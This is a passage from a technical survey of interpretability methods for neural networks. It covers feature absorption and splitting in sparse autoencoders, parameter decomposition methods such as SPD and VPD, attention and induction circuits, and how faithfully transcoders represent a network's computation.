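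Other researchers have made the test data more realistic. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides the features into groups of equal size and makes features in the same group tend to occur together. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) includes a version in which a feature's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank (a Zipf distribution). The stated reason is that features in large models often have similarly uneven frequencies. Both papers study only sparse autoencoders.

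*SynthSAEBench* (2026) controls the frequency and correlation of features separately. For each input, it draws a list of correlated, normally distributed numbers, one per feature, and turns a feature on if its number passes a threshold. The threshold sets how often the feature is on, and the correlations determine which features tend to be on together. For two features that are each on 5 per cent of the time, a correlation of 0.5 between the underlying numbers raises the chance that the second is on when the first is on from 5 to about 24 per cent. Setting all correlations to zero and all frequencies equal gives the on-off rule of the decomposition papers, so their toy inputs are close to a special case of this generator.

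*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a version with 16,384 features to check whether common quality scores for sparse autoencoders agree with their true quality. The feature frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, and the autoencoders have only 4,096 latents, so they can't represent every feature. One measure of true quality pairs each latent with the feature it correlates with best and checks whether both are active on the same inputs. The direction score in the decomposition papers compares only weights, so it could not detect when a part with the right direction is active at the wrong times.

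None of these works decomposes a network's weights, and the toy models in the APD and SPD papers all use independent features. Whether parameter decomposition recovers correlated features is therefore still mostly a theoretical question. Researchers could test it directly with little compute by training the toy model of superposition on inputs from a generator like that of *SynthSAEBench*, decomposing it, and comparing the parts with the columns of $W$. The generator draws each feature's magnitude separately, which is the easier case for parameter decomposition. To include the harder case, researchers would have to make the magnitudes nearly constant, so that when features are active together, their magnitudes have an almost fixed ratio.

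## Feature hierarchy, splitting and absorption

Features are most strongly correlated when one is a special case of another. Two features form a hierarchy if one, the child, occurs only when the other, the parent, also occurs. For example, a comma feature is a child of a punctuation feature, because commas are one kind of punctuation mark. Text contains many such pairs, but the toy models in the APD and SPD papers contain none.

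In sparse autoencoders, feature hierarchies cause two problems, splitting and absorption. In splitting, more specific latents replace a general one. A small autoencoder may have one latent for punctuation marks, while a larger one has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general. In absorption, the general latent remains but no longer responds to some of the cases it should cover. For example, a latent that is active on female names stops responding to "Lily" once another latent specialises in that name. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives both examples. Absorption is easier to miss, because someone who looks only at the texts on which the general latent is active will see only female names and won't notice the exception.

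### Absorption in sparse autoencoders

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the problem and traced it to the sparsity penalty. They built artificial activations from four features whose directions were at right angles, each with a magnitude of exactly 1 when on. The first feature was on 25 per cent of the time and the other three 5 per cent each. When all four were independent, an autoencoder with four latents recovered them perfectly. The researchers then allowed the second feature (the child) to be on only when the first (the parent) was, while keeping its overall frequency at 5 per cent. The parent's latent now did not activate when the child was on, and the child's latent added the sum of both directions to the reconstruction. The autoencoder still recovered the two unrelated features perfectly.

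With one latent per feature, the parent and child together use an average of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 active latents per input. Absorption reduces this to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. The classic penalty depends on the size of the activations rather than their number, but it falls too. If each latent's output direction has length 1, the child's latent can write both features with an activation of √2, whereas two separate latents need activations of 1 each, for a total of 2. Reconstruction is perfect either way, so absorption has the lower loss, and more data or longer training would not remove it.

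Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. They tested Google's Gemma-2-2B on naming a word's first letter, a task where the correct answer is always known. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, gave them the direction for each letter, and they looked for matching latents in published sparse autoencoders. One latent responded to most words starting with S but not to "short". A second latent, which responds to forms of "short", supplied the missing information. Its direction had only about a fifth of the main latent's alignment with the probe, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Removing this second latent affected the model's answer for "short" far more than removing any other. Once the researchers had subtracted the probe's direction from the latent, removing the latent no longer had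 a significant effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred autoencoders they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably understates the problem, because it counts a case only if the letter's main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent clearly dominates. They also saw splitting, for example one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase one. They consider this fairly harmless, since both latents are easy to find.

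These results support the use of toy models only when the models include feature hierarchies. Four artificial features were enough to reproduce a failure that occurs in language models, but the same autoencoder recovered the features perfectly when they were independent.

### Matryoshka autoencoders and later work

Bussmann and colleagues changed the training objective. A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls, orders its latents and has to reconstruct the activations $a$ several times, each time from only the first $m$ of them:

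$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}} \lVert a - \hat{a}_m\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is a list of increasing dictionary sizes and $\hat{a}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. A limit or penalty on the number of active latents applies as usual. Suppose the latent for female names comes early and the one for "Lily" comes late. The general latent has to stay active on "Lily", because the small dictionaries can't use the specialised latent and would otherwise reconstruct the name badly.

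They tested this on a tree of on-or-off features. An ordinary autoencoder showed absorption, while the Matryoshka version recovered the tree almost exactly. The comparison wasn't entirely even, because training steered the Matryoshka version towards the true average number of active features, 1.23 per input. Nobody knows that number for a language model, or the right $k$ for APD.

The advantage nevertheless carried over to Gemma-2-2B. With 65,536 latents and an average of 40 active per token, the Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an otherwise similar autoencoder. The Matryoshka version needed one latent per first letter instead of three. However, it explained 70 per cent of the variance in the activations instead of 72, and took about 50 per cent longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that absorption results from short-sighted training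 objectives and is not a fundamental limit of the method.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, look for the point at which a general latent becomes cheaper than several specific ones. In their model, each child is the parent's direction plus a part of its own with size $\alpha$, and $k$ children are active at once. Using one latent per child costs $\lambda k$, where $\lambda$ is the price of an active latent. Using the parent alone costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent is therefore cheaper when

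$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

The threshold is $2\alpha^2$ with two active children and approaches $\alpha^2$ as the number of active children grows. With only one active child, using the parent alone never gives a lower loss. Zhang and colleagues also call this outcome absorption, but here the parent replaces its children, whereas in the "short" example the child replaces its parent.

The formula matched all 30 of their synthetic settings to within about 5 per cent, but this check mostly confirms the algebra because it compares the losses of the two options directly. Trained autoencoders switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In autoencoders for the language model Pythia-160m, the relation between parent and child directions followed the predicted order across families of words, with partial correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers. Zhang and colleagues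 developed this measure after their preregistered measure turned out to depend mainly on family size, but they settled its definition before testing it on new families. The results suggest that the sparsity penalty shapes how autoencoders represent hierarchies in language models as well as in toy data.

### Why parameter decomposition resists splitting

Splitting is difficult in parameter decomposition because the parts must sum to the original weights and unimportant parts must be removable in any combination. Transcoders have neither constraint. In the toy model with the added identity matrix, SPD found no more parts than the matrix's rank, as expected. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues write that their method does not suffer from splitting "either in principle or in practice".

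A small example shows how masking exposes the lookup table, the extreme case of splitting. Suppose a matrix passes two-dimensional activations on unchanged, and the training data consist of 100 inputs $v_1,\dots,v_{100}$ of length 1, pointing in evenly spread directions. The lookup table gives each input its own piece $v_i v_i^\top$, which counts as important only on that input. These pieces add up to 50 times the identity matrix, so the table needs a closing piece that never counts as important:

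$$I = \sum_{i=1}^{100} v_i v_i^\top - 49\,I$$

If we delete everything unimportant on input $v_i$, only the input's own piece remains, and it returns exactly $v_i$. The table therefore looks perfect, with one active piece per input. Random masks partly restore the other 99 pieces and the closing piece. Their contributions cancel on average, but not in any particular draw, because the closing piece alone can contribute anything from 0 to −49 times the input. The typical error is about 14 times the length of the correct output. An adversary can make the error 49 times that length by removing only the closing piece, or by removing everything unimportant except the closing piece.

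A component can count as unimportant on an input only if it barely responds to that input or if its output doesn't affect the rest of the network. Few low-rank components can meet this condition when they share a low-dimensional space. In two dimensions, a rank-one component outputs zero only for inputs along a single line, so 100 components can't each output zero on the 99 inputs handled by the others.

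Dividing a part in two doesn't reduce the penalty in SPD either, as Bushnaq and colleagues explain in a footnote to the paper. If an autoencoder penalized the square of each activation, replacing one latent with an activation of 1 by two with activations of ½ would halve the penalty. SPD instead penalizes each part's importance. Both halves are still needed for the output, so both have an importance of about 1 and the penalty doubles.

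### Counting live subcomponents

To test whether VPD splits mechanisms whenever it has room, Bushnaq and colleagues trained four decompositions of the 67M model, with half, one, two and four times as many subcomponents as their main run (about 19,500 to 156,000). Splitting would have produced more live subcomponents in the larger decompositions, but the number stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. The transcoders they trained for comparison used nearly all their latents, both with dictionaries of about 4,000 and with dictionaries of about 32,000.

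The extra latents in a larger dictionary could represent new features rather than split ones, but Bushnaq and colleagues report that a geometric comparison confirmed splitting in their transcoders. Bussmann and colleagues cite a similar finding for sparse autoencoders. When researchers doubled the size of one, only a third of the latents in the larger version represented new concepts.

The 6,500 to 7,000 live subcomponents in this test are hard to reconcile with the 9,972 reported for the main run. The test counts a subcomponent as live if it is active at least once per million tokens, while the main run requires its average importance to exceed one millionth. Because importance can't be greater than 1, any subcomponent that counts as live in the main run should be active more than once per million tokens, and so meet the test's definition too. The test's count should therefore be higher,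 unless it uses a stricter threshold for "active" or the runs differed in some other way. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that many tiny activations aren't meaningful, which makes a cut-off hard to choose. Comparisons among the four runs are unaffected as long as all four use the same definition.

The flat count is good evidence that VPD doesn't use spare capacity to memorise ever narrower contexts. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same behaviour in every model they decomposed with SPD or VPD, including toy models and the one trained on short stories. But the count doesn't show that the live subcomponents are the right ones. In the 67M model, for example, six subcomponents of a single MLP output matrix respond specifically to the first character of emoticons such as ":)". These could be six real mechanisms or fragments of fewer, and the count would be equally stable either way.

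### Whether absorption is ruled out too

Absorption can satisfy both constraints. The following calculation is not from the SPD or VPD papers. Take a matrix $W$ that has one column $P$ for a parent feature and another column $C$ for its child. Let $e_p$ and $e_c$ be the inputs with only the parent or only the child on, each with magnitude 1. The same matrix can then be written in two ways:

$$W = P\,e_p^\top + C\,e_c^\top = P\,(e_p-e_c)^\top + (P+C)\,e_c^\top$$

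The first is the true split, with one part per column. In the second, the general part reads the parent's magnitude minus the child's. If both magnitudes are always 1 when the features are on, this difference is 1 when only the parent is on and 0 when both are on. The other part reads only the child and writes both columns. As in the sparse autoencoders, the general part is inactive on "Lily", and the part for "Lily" also contributes "female name".

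The absorbed split is exactly faithful and needs only one active part when the parent and child features are both present, whereas the true split needs two. No mask can reveal a fault in it, as with the blended parts of correlated features. The table shows the number of active parts over 10,000 inputs, with the parent on in 500 of them. In the first two rows, the child is on in 100 of those 500. In the last row, exactly one of three children is on whenever the parent is on.

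| Features | Active parts, true split | Active parts, alternative split | Live parts, true split | Live parts, alternative split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One child, equal fixed magnitudes | 600 | 500 | 2 | 2 |
| One child, independent magnitudes | 600 | 600 | 2 | 2 |
| Three children, equal fixed magnitudes | 1,000 | 500 | 4 | 3 |

With fixed magnitudes, the importance penalty favours absorption. VPD's frequency penalty does too, at about 4,100 compared with 5,150 for the true split (before scaling). The incentive per input is stronger than in an autoencoder with the classic penalty, because when both features are on, absorption halves the importance penalty but reduces the autoencoder's penalty by only 29 per cent, from 2 to √2. Making the child feature rarer doesn't remove the incentive. If two features are merely correlated, the true columns are optimal when the features rarely occur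 together. In a hierarchy, the child never occurs without the parent, which leaves only two kinds of input, the parent alone and both together, and each part of the absorbed split is inactive on one of them.

If the magnitudes vary independently, the general part no longer reads zero when both features are on, and the saving disappears. But the losses still don't single out the true split. For any number $t$,

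$$W = P\,(e_p - t\,e_c)^\top + (C + tP)\,e_c^\top$$

is also faithful and needs the same number of active parts. Setting $t=0$ gives the true split and $t=1$ the absorbed one, and training could end anywhere in between.

The last row of the table describes classic splitting. Suppose every punctuation mark is a comma, a full stop or a question mark. Three parts can then each write "punctuation" together with one specific mark, and the leftover piece reads the parent's magnitude minus the sum of the children's, which is always zero. The general part therefore disappears, even though the network has a separate column for it. So the claim that parameter decomposition avoids splitting in principle needs qualifying. The constraints prevent the creation of more narrow parts than the space allows, but a method can still replace a general part with specific ones that each have their own direction.

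Counting live subcomponents can't detect any of this. Absorption leaves the count at two, and the punctuation example reduces it from four to three.

Fixed magnitudes do occur in language models. In the 67M model, position information enters only inside the attention layers, so the first layer's query, key and value matrices receive exactly the same activations every time a given token appears. Whatever features those activations contain for "Lily" always appear in the same ratio. Crowding limits how far absorption can go in these matrices, because each activation has only 768 dimensions. A part can be exactly inactive on at most 767 linearly independent inputs, far fewer than the vocabulary's 50,277 tokens, so absorption can make a general part exactly inactive on only a limited number of the tokens it would otherwise respond to.

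Absorption would matter most to someone editing the model. Deleting the "Lily" part would remove the information that Lily is a female name along with whatever is specific to Lily, while deleting the general "female name" part would remove that information for every name except Lily. Chanin and colleagues raise a similar concern about using latents to monitor a model for bias or deception, because the few cases where a latent fails to activate could be the ones that matter.

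The published splitting tests for SPD and VPD, the identity matrix and the live count, don't involve a known hierarchy. A toy test with one would take little work, since *From Flat to Hierarchical (2025)* has already adapted Bussmann and colleagues' synthetic data to other kinds of autoencoder. But the standard toy model of superposition would be too easy because it uses $W$ for both input and output. If one mask governs both uses and $P$ and $C$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the absorbed split returns 0 for the parent and 2 for the child instead of 1 for each, so training would not produce it. A fair test needs a separate output matrix, as language models have, and features with fixed magnitudes.

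Researchers could repeat the first-letter test on the 67M model with subcomponents in place of latents, if a model this small represents spelling well enough. One published example suggests that absorption is not universal there. Bushnaq and colleagues can reproduce the model's prediction of a closing angle bracket after "< u , v" with 14 subcomponents. Two of them are in the last layer's MLP input matrix, and one of these two responds to a wider range of closing delimiters than the other. If absorption were complete, the more general subcomponent should have been unnecessary. The evidence is weak because it concerns a single prompt and the 14 subcomponents fail to reproduce the prediction under adversarial masks.

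## Attention and sequences

Attention creates two difficulties that don't arise in the SPD paper's toy models, which have no attention layers or word order. A subcomponent can matter at one occurrence of a word but not at another, depending on the surrounding text. A single computation can also involve several positions and attention heads.

### The same word at two positions

Christensen and Smith illustrate the first difficulty with the text "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". When the model predicts what follows "manager", the second "bank" probably matters more than the first. But in a model like the 67M model, whose first attention layer receives the same activations every time a token appears, each value subcomponent in that layer has the same inner activation at both occurrences. SPD's importance predictors process one position at a time, so they must assign both occurrences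 the same importance. They can mark a subcomponent as needed at both, which overstates how much of the network the model uses, or at neither, which damages the output.

Christensen and Smith therefore gave the predictors an attention layer of their own. For each position $n$, a small network with one attention head collects information from the other positions into a summary $\bar{x}_n$. The importance of subcomponent $c$ then depends on both the summary and the position's own activations $x_n$:

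$$g_{c,n} = \sigma\bigl(\gamma_c(\bar{x}_n,\,x_n)\bigr), \qquad \bar{x}_n = \sum_{n'} A_{n,n'}\,v_{n'}$$

Here $A_{n,n'}$ is the share of attention that position $n$ gives to position $n'$, $v_{n'}$ is the information taken from position $n'$, $\gamma_c$ is the subcomponent's own small network, and $\sigma$ keeps the result roughly between 0 and 1. Learned position encodings let the predictor account for word order. On sequences of 1,024 tokens, this slows training from nine steps per second to six. Christensen and Smith used this predictor for their toy model but not for GPT-2 small.

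### A toy model of induction

Christensen and Smith's toy model takes sequences of 64 tokens, nearly all drawn at random from a vocabulary of 128. A special token $s$ appears twice, once at a random place and once at the end. The model has to predict $m$, the token that followed the first $s$. If the sequence contains "s 42", the correct answer after the final $s$ is 42.

The model has two attention layers with one head each, no MLP layers and only 16 activations per position. According to Christensen and Smith, it can solve the task only in two steps. In the first layer, $m$ attends to the $s$ before it and is marked as following $s$. In the second layer, the final $s$ attends to the marked position and copies the identity of $m$. A head like this, which copies what followed an earlier occurrence of a token, is called an induction head. Christensen and Smith therefore knew the circuit's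 outline in advance.

They started with 100 subcomponents per matrix. The table shows how many the decomposition ended up using, and how many were active on average at each kind of position:

| Matrix | Used in total | At the first s | At m | At the final s | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, query | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.001 |
| First layer, key | 1 | 1.000 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.183 |
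| First layer, value | 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second layer, query | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Second layer, key | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Second layer, value | 11 | 0 | 5.053 | 0 | 0 |

The active positions match the expected circuit. The second value matrix needs more subcomponents than the others because it has to convey which of 128 tokens $m$ is, whereas a single number is enough to mark a token as following $s$. Christensen and Smith believe that identifying $m$ takes more than one direction. No one knew beforehand how many it should take, so finding eleven subcomponents doesn't test the method the way the five columns of the toy model of superposition do.

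The toy task is also easier than induction in a language model. Its recurring token is always $s$, so one direction can suffice in the query and key matrices. In a language model any token can recur, so these matrices need many directions to compare the current token with all earlier ones.

### What the importance predictor may be doing

A single subcomponent in each of the first layer's query and key matrices seems too few. The following argument is not from the paper. With one subcomponent each, the score that determines how strongly position $i$ attends to position $j$ is a product:

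$$Z_{i,j} = \kappa\,a_i\,b_j$$

Here $a_i$ is what the query subcomponent reads at position $i$, $b_j$ is what the key subcomponent reads at position $j$, and $\kappa$ is a constant. Since $m$ can be almost anywhere in the sequence, the score for attending to $s$ has to be high at almost every position after $s$. A token five places after $s$ would then attend to it about as strongly as $m$ does and receive the same mark. The readings $a_i$ could avoid this by shrinking steeply from each position to the next, but they could hardly do so over 60 positions.

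In the decomposed model, $m$ stands out because the query subcomponent is switched on there and almost nowhere else. The importance predictor determines where the subcomponent is switched on, and it has its own attention and position encodings. The predictor may therefore be finding the token after $s$, which the original model does with its weights. The weights the original uses for this can sit in the 99 other subcomponents of each matrix, since the faithfulness loss constrains only the sum of the subcomponents.

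Random masks should discourage this, because they partly restore the query subcomponent at other positions. But the reconstruction error of 0.0001 that Christensen and Smith report comes from a test that uses the importances themselves as masks, which would not reveal the problem. They also compared SPD with a method that removes each matrix's weakest singular directions for as long as the output stays almost the same. SPD needed fewer directions. Switching subcomponents on and off by position could explain part of the difference, since the other method has to use the same matrix at every position. A direct check would be to keep only the subcomponents in the table and leave them on at every position.

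The decomposition's attention patterns also differ from the original model's, mainly in the first layer, where the KL divergence is 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second. Christensen and Smith don't explain the difference. It may be harmless, because training considered only the prediction at the final position, and most of the first layer's attention doesn't affect that prediction. But the decomposition could still be misleading about what the first layer does. For example, if the original model attends to the previous token at many positions, the decomposition would show only the one case that affects the answer. A decomposition that reproduces the output almost perfectly therefore may not have captured the attention patterns.

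### What remains after removing a query-key circuit

Removing every query or key subcomponent makes attention uniform, as in GPT-2 small. All the scores become zero, so softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to 1, gives them equal shares. In the toy model, a token at position 20 with no active query subcomponent still takes a twentieth of its input from each position up to and including its own. If one of those positions holds the first $s$, the token receives a weak copy of the mark meant for $m$.

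According to Bushnaq and colleagues, one advantage of working with weights is that researchers don't have to choose a baseline, the value that replaces a removed activation. But removing weights in an attention layer introduces its own baseline, uniform attention. A head that averages over the whole text would appear to need no query-key mechanism, although averaging is a real computation. Counts of active subcomponents can therefore understate what an attention layer does.

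### How queries and keys combine

For the 67M model, Bushnaq and colleagues focused on the second attention layer (layer 1 in their numbering). It has 15 live subcomponents in the query matrix, 48 in the key matrix, 226 in the value matrix and 97 in the output matrix. As in the toy model, the query and key matrices, which determine where the layer attends, have fewer live subcomponents than the value and output matrices, which carry information from the attended positions.

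A query subcomponent has no effect without a matching key, so the natural unit of analysis is a pair. Let $x_t$ be the activations at the current position and $x_{t'}$ those at an earlier one, $\tau = t-t'$ positions back. Each head $h$ computes a query and a key. With both matrices written as sums of subcomponents, these are

$$q^h_t = \sum_c (\vec{V}_{Q,c}\cdot x_t)\,\vec{U}^h_{Q,c}, \qquad k^h_{t'} = \sum_{c'} (\vec{V}_{K,c'}\cdot x_{t'})\,\vec{U}^h_{K,c'}$$

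The model uses rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. Only the difference between the two rotations affects the score, so a single rotation matrix $R_\tau$ can represent it. Apart from a constant factor, the attention score is $(q^h_t)^\top R_\tau\,k^h_{t'}$, and multiplying out the sums gives

$$Z^h_{t,t'} = \sum_{c,c'} (\vec{V}_{Q,c}\cdot x_t)\,\Bigl[(\vec{U}^h_{Q,c})^\top R_\tau\,\vec{U}^h_{K,c'}\Bigr]\,(\vec{V}_{K,c'}\cdot x_{t'})$$

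Each term belongs to one pair of query and key subcomponents and has three factors: what the query subcomponent reads at the current position, how well the two write directions match in this head at this distance, and what the key subcomponent reads at the earlier position. The middle factor depends only on the weights, so researchers can calculate it without running text through the model. Each head has 720 such pairs, from 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents.

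The formula also shows why subcomponents can span heads. All six heads share the read directions $\vec{V}$, while each has its own section of the write directions $\vec{U}$. Bushnaq and colleagues found that no query or key subcomponent was confined to a single head. They treat this as only weak evidence that heads share computations, because a subcomponent can have weights in a head without doing anything important there.

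### Attending to recent tokens

Language models commonly have a head that attends mostly to the previous token. In the 67M model's second layer, one head gives the previous token about 60 per cent of its attention on average, and several others give it a substantial share. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this to one query subcomponent, which is causally important on 96.7 per cent of tokens, and one key subcomponent, which is causally important on 99.8 per cent.

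Two parts that are almost always on can produce this behaviour because the rotation makes their contribution to the score vary with distance. Without the rotation, if both readings were exactly constant, the pair would add the same amount to every score, which would not change the softmax output. In a simplified example where the middle factor is $\cos(0.5(\tau-1))$, the factor is 1 for the previous token, then 0.88, 0.54, 0.07 and −0.42 for the four tokens before that, whatever those tokens are. A real head combines many rotations of different speeds, so the match can stay weak at long distances. In the 67M model, this pair's match is strongest at short distances and weak or negative further back, in several heads at once.

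Ablation supports this account. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent had no discernible effect. Subtracting only this pair's contribution from the attention scores eliminated the attention to recent tokens.

They conclude that the pair performs one computation distributed across heads. But SPD and VPD would probably find a single query subcomponent even if each head had its own separate circuit. Two heads could have independent query mechanisms that read the same direction and write to separate sections of the query matrix. Because they share a reading direction, these mechanisms would add up to a single rank-one matrix, like the eight circuits in the ping-pong example. If both are needed on the same tokens, merging them halves the importance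 penalty. Ablating the merged piece would affect both heads, as the experiment found. A decomposition can therefore show that the heads respond to the same direction without showing that they work together.

The information the heads move could help separate these possibilities. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that the heads' value matrices read from, giving more weight to directions along which the activations vary more. The overlap was about what they would expect from random matrices, or slightly lower, so the information carried from the recent past seems to differ mostly from head to head. One possible reason is that each head can read only 128 of the 768 dimensions, so several heads together can move more than one head can. But the effects are weak, and separate heads that had specialised in different information would give the same result.

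The same query subcomponent, which is almost always on, also takes part in a second behaviour. It pairs with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common connecting words, and that is causally important on 16 per cent of tokens. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Some heads attend to boundaries a few tokens back, and another attends to boundaries much further away. Removing the query subcomponent would disrupt both this behaviour and the first, so someone who wants to edit only one would do better to change the key subcomponent.

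### The "it is" detector

A more selective query subcomponent is a real example of the "bank" problem. It has a large inner activation on most forms of "to be" and on similar verbs such as "seems". But it is usually causally important only when the verb follows a word like "it", "there" or "here", as in "it is" and "there seems". After "he" or "they", the same verb usually produces a large inner activation but no causal importance.

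Bushnaq and colleagues explain this with the keys. The query subcomponent interacts strongly with two key subcomponents, one that responds to "it" and one that responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Without a suitable earlier word, the query matches nothing and can't affect the attention pattern. The query and the "it" key interact mainly in one head, with a small contribution from a second. This pair also matches too broadly, so a verb late in a text often attends to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence.

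A predictor given only the inner activation could not distinguish "it is" from "he is". VPD's importance predictor avoids this by processing the entire text in both directions, although the language model cannot use later tokens. The predictor needs the later tokens because a key at one position matters only if a later position has a query that matches it. The extra information is justified, but it also makes it easier for the predictor to do computation that the model should do, as may have happened in the toy induction model.

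### Mechanisms spread over positions and layers

The induction circuit needs two attention layers, the second of which uses information moved by the first. Bushnaq and colleagues found signs of a similar arrangement in how a model predicts the closing angle bracket after "< u , v". The second layer's attention carries information about the opening bracket to "v", where it helps activate a query in the third layer. That query is specific to closing delimiters and matches keys for opening ones.

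The intact model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing the second layer's relevant attention outputs at "v" reduces it to 0.015, and removing the third layer's reduces it to 0.02. Without the third layer's outputs, the model still predicts a closing delimiter but assigns more probability to other kinds, with ")" rising from 0.079 to 0.279. These ablations show that the prediction depends on both layers. The evidence that one layer feeds the other comes from attributions, which are gradient-based estimates. They can be too low when a head gives nearly all its attention to one token, because small changes in the attention scores then barely change the attention pattern.

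VPD's grouping method can't recover a circuit of this kind, because it groups subcomponents only by whether they are important at the same position. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this and note that an induction head's query and key parts might never be active at the same position. In the toy model, the first layer's query, key and value subcomponents together perform the first step, but the query is active at $m$ and the other two at $s$. The second layer's key and values, which belong to the next step, are also active at $m$. Grouping by position would therefore tend to split each step and join pieces of different steps.

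### Attempts based on activations

Researchers who work with activations have faced the same difficulties. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe several attempts made at the AI company Anthropic, and ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting. Their main hypothesis is attention superposition, in which a layer's attention features are spread across its heads instead of each having its own head.

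To test for attention superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained multitoken transcoders on an 18-layer transformer. Each latent reads from one position and writes to another, moving information with a weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns. When the researchers restricted each latent to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active latents to reach the same error. The latents were also harder to interpret and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers consider these results moderate evidence for attention superposition.

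*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) reports that about 25 per cent of its learned attention units are spread across several heads. In the 67M model, every query and key subcomponent has weights in more than one head. These findings may be compatible, because the units and criteria differ and VPD tends to merge whatever reads the same direction. Bushnaq and colleagues also use the term "attention superposition" more narrowly, to mean that a layer performs more computations than it has heads. A computation can be spread across heads without this being true.

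Jermyn and colleagues also asked how many directions of information each attention behaviour moves. They found a smooth range, although they had expected two separate groups: simple associations that move one direction and copying behaviours that move many. The toy induction model has one subcomponent in its first value matrix and eleven in its second, so it resembles the two extremes but doesn't test the range between them.

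Multitoken transcoders take the attention patterns from the original model, so they can't explain why the model attends where it does. Jermyn and colleagues call this their biggest remaining question. They tried learning pairs of query and key features in which each query feature interacts with only one key feature. With rank-one features, they struggled to reproduce the attention patterns using a reasonable number of active pairs. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the performance, and adding more features didn't help. They suspect that a reasonable number of rank-one features may not be enough, so they moved on to higher-rank features.

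VPD's subcomponents also have rank one, but any query can combine with any key. For example, the query subcomponent that is almost always on in the 67M model takes part in attention both to recent tokens and to boundaries. A method that allows each query only one key would need two copies of it. This may make VPD better suited to attention, but the two efforts are hard to compare because they used different models and different training targets. Jermyn and colleagues trained their features to match attention patterns, whereas VPD is trained to match the model's output. The toy induction model shows that the output can match closely even when the attention patterns do not.

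According to Bushnaq and colleagues, later activation-based work by Kamath and colleagues extended attribution graphs to attention layers but did not find units that can be distributed across heads. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that VPD may be the first method to decompose such computations satisfactorily. Testing that claim would require a model in which researchers know how computations are spread across heads. Christensen and Smith's model is unsuitable because it has only one head per layer. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* cites a constructed example that may be suitable, with five known attention units spread over two heads. Applying VPD to it would show whether the method recovers all five units or merges those that read the same direction.

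## Transcoders and parameter components on the same language model

Activation-based methods have had trouble with attention, but they are well established for MLP layers, where researchers often use transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore compared VPD with transcoders on the MLP layers of the 67M model. The outcome depends heavily on how the transcoders are trained, because a transcoder can match a layer's outputs without computing them the way the layer does.

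### How a transcoder can take another route

The classic training loss of a transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder's, but its target is the MLP layer's output for the input $x$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted output and $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$. Neither term refers to the layer's weights or neurons. If two transcoders predict equally well, training favours the sparser one, whether or not it works like the layer.

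A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom. In the notation of *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training such transcoders, $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell\to\ell'}$ maps the latents of layer $\ell$ to the output of a later layer $\ell'$. The predicted output of layer $\ell'$ is then a sum over that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell\le\ell'} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell\to\ell'}\,z^{\ell} + b^{\ell'}$$

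In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, Olah (2025) compares the problem to sorting, where different algorithms produce the same sorted list. He argues that it matters less for sparse autoencoders, which only describe what the activations contain. A transcoder replaces a computation, so it can misrepresent how the model works and then fail on unfamiliar inputs. An ordinary transcoder can't diverge far from the model's computation because it has to predict the true output of every layer, just as two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same program.

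### A memorised input

Olah's toy network computes the absolute value of each input with two neurons:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each $x_i$ is either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. On such data, a transcoder recovers the two neurons for each input almost exactly. Olah then replaced about 5 per cent of the inputs with one fixed input $p$, whose first three entries are 1 and whose other entries are 0. The transcoder now learned an additional latent that responds to $p$ and writes $p$:

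$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x - b)$$

Here $\lambda$ and $b$ are learned numbers. The original network doesn't treat $p$ specially, so the latent represents something that the network never learned. The latents for the first three entries also changed so that they didn't activate on $p$. Rewarding sparsity favours this solution because it needs only the memorised latent to be active on $p$, while the correct solution needs three active latents. Olah found that whether such latents form depends on the product of how often $p$ occurs and how strongly training rewards sparsity.

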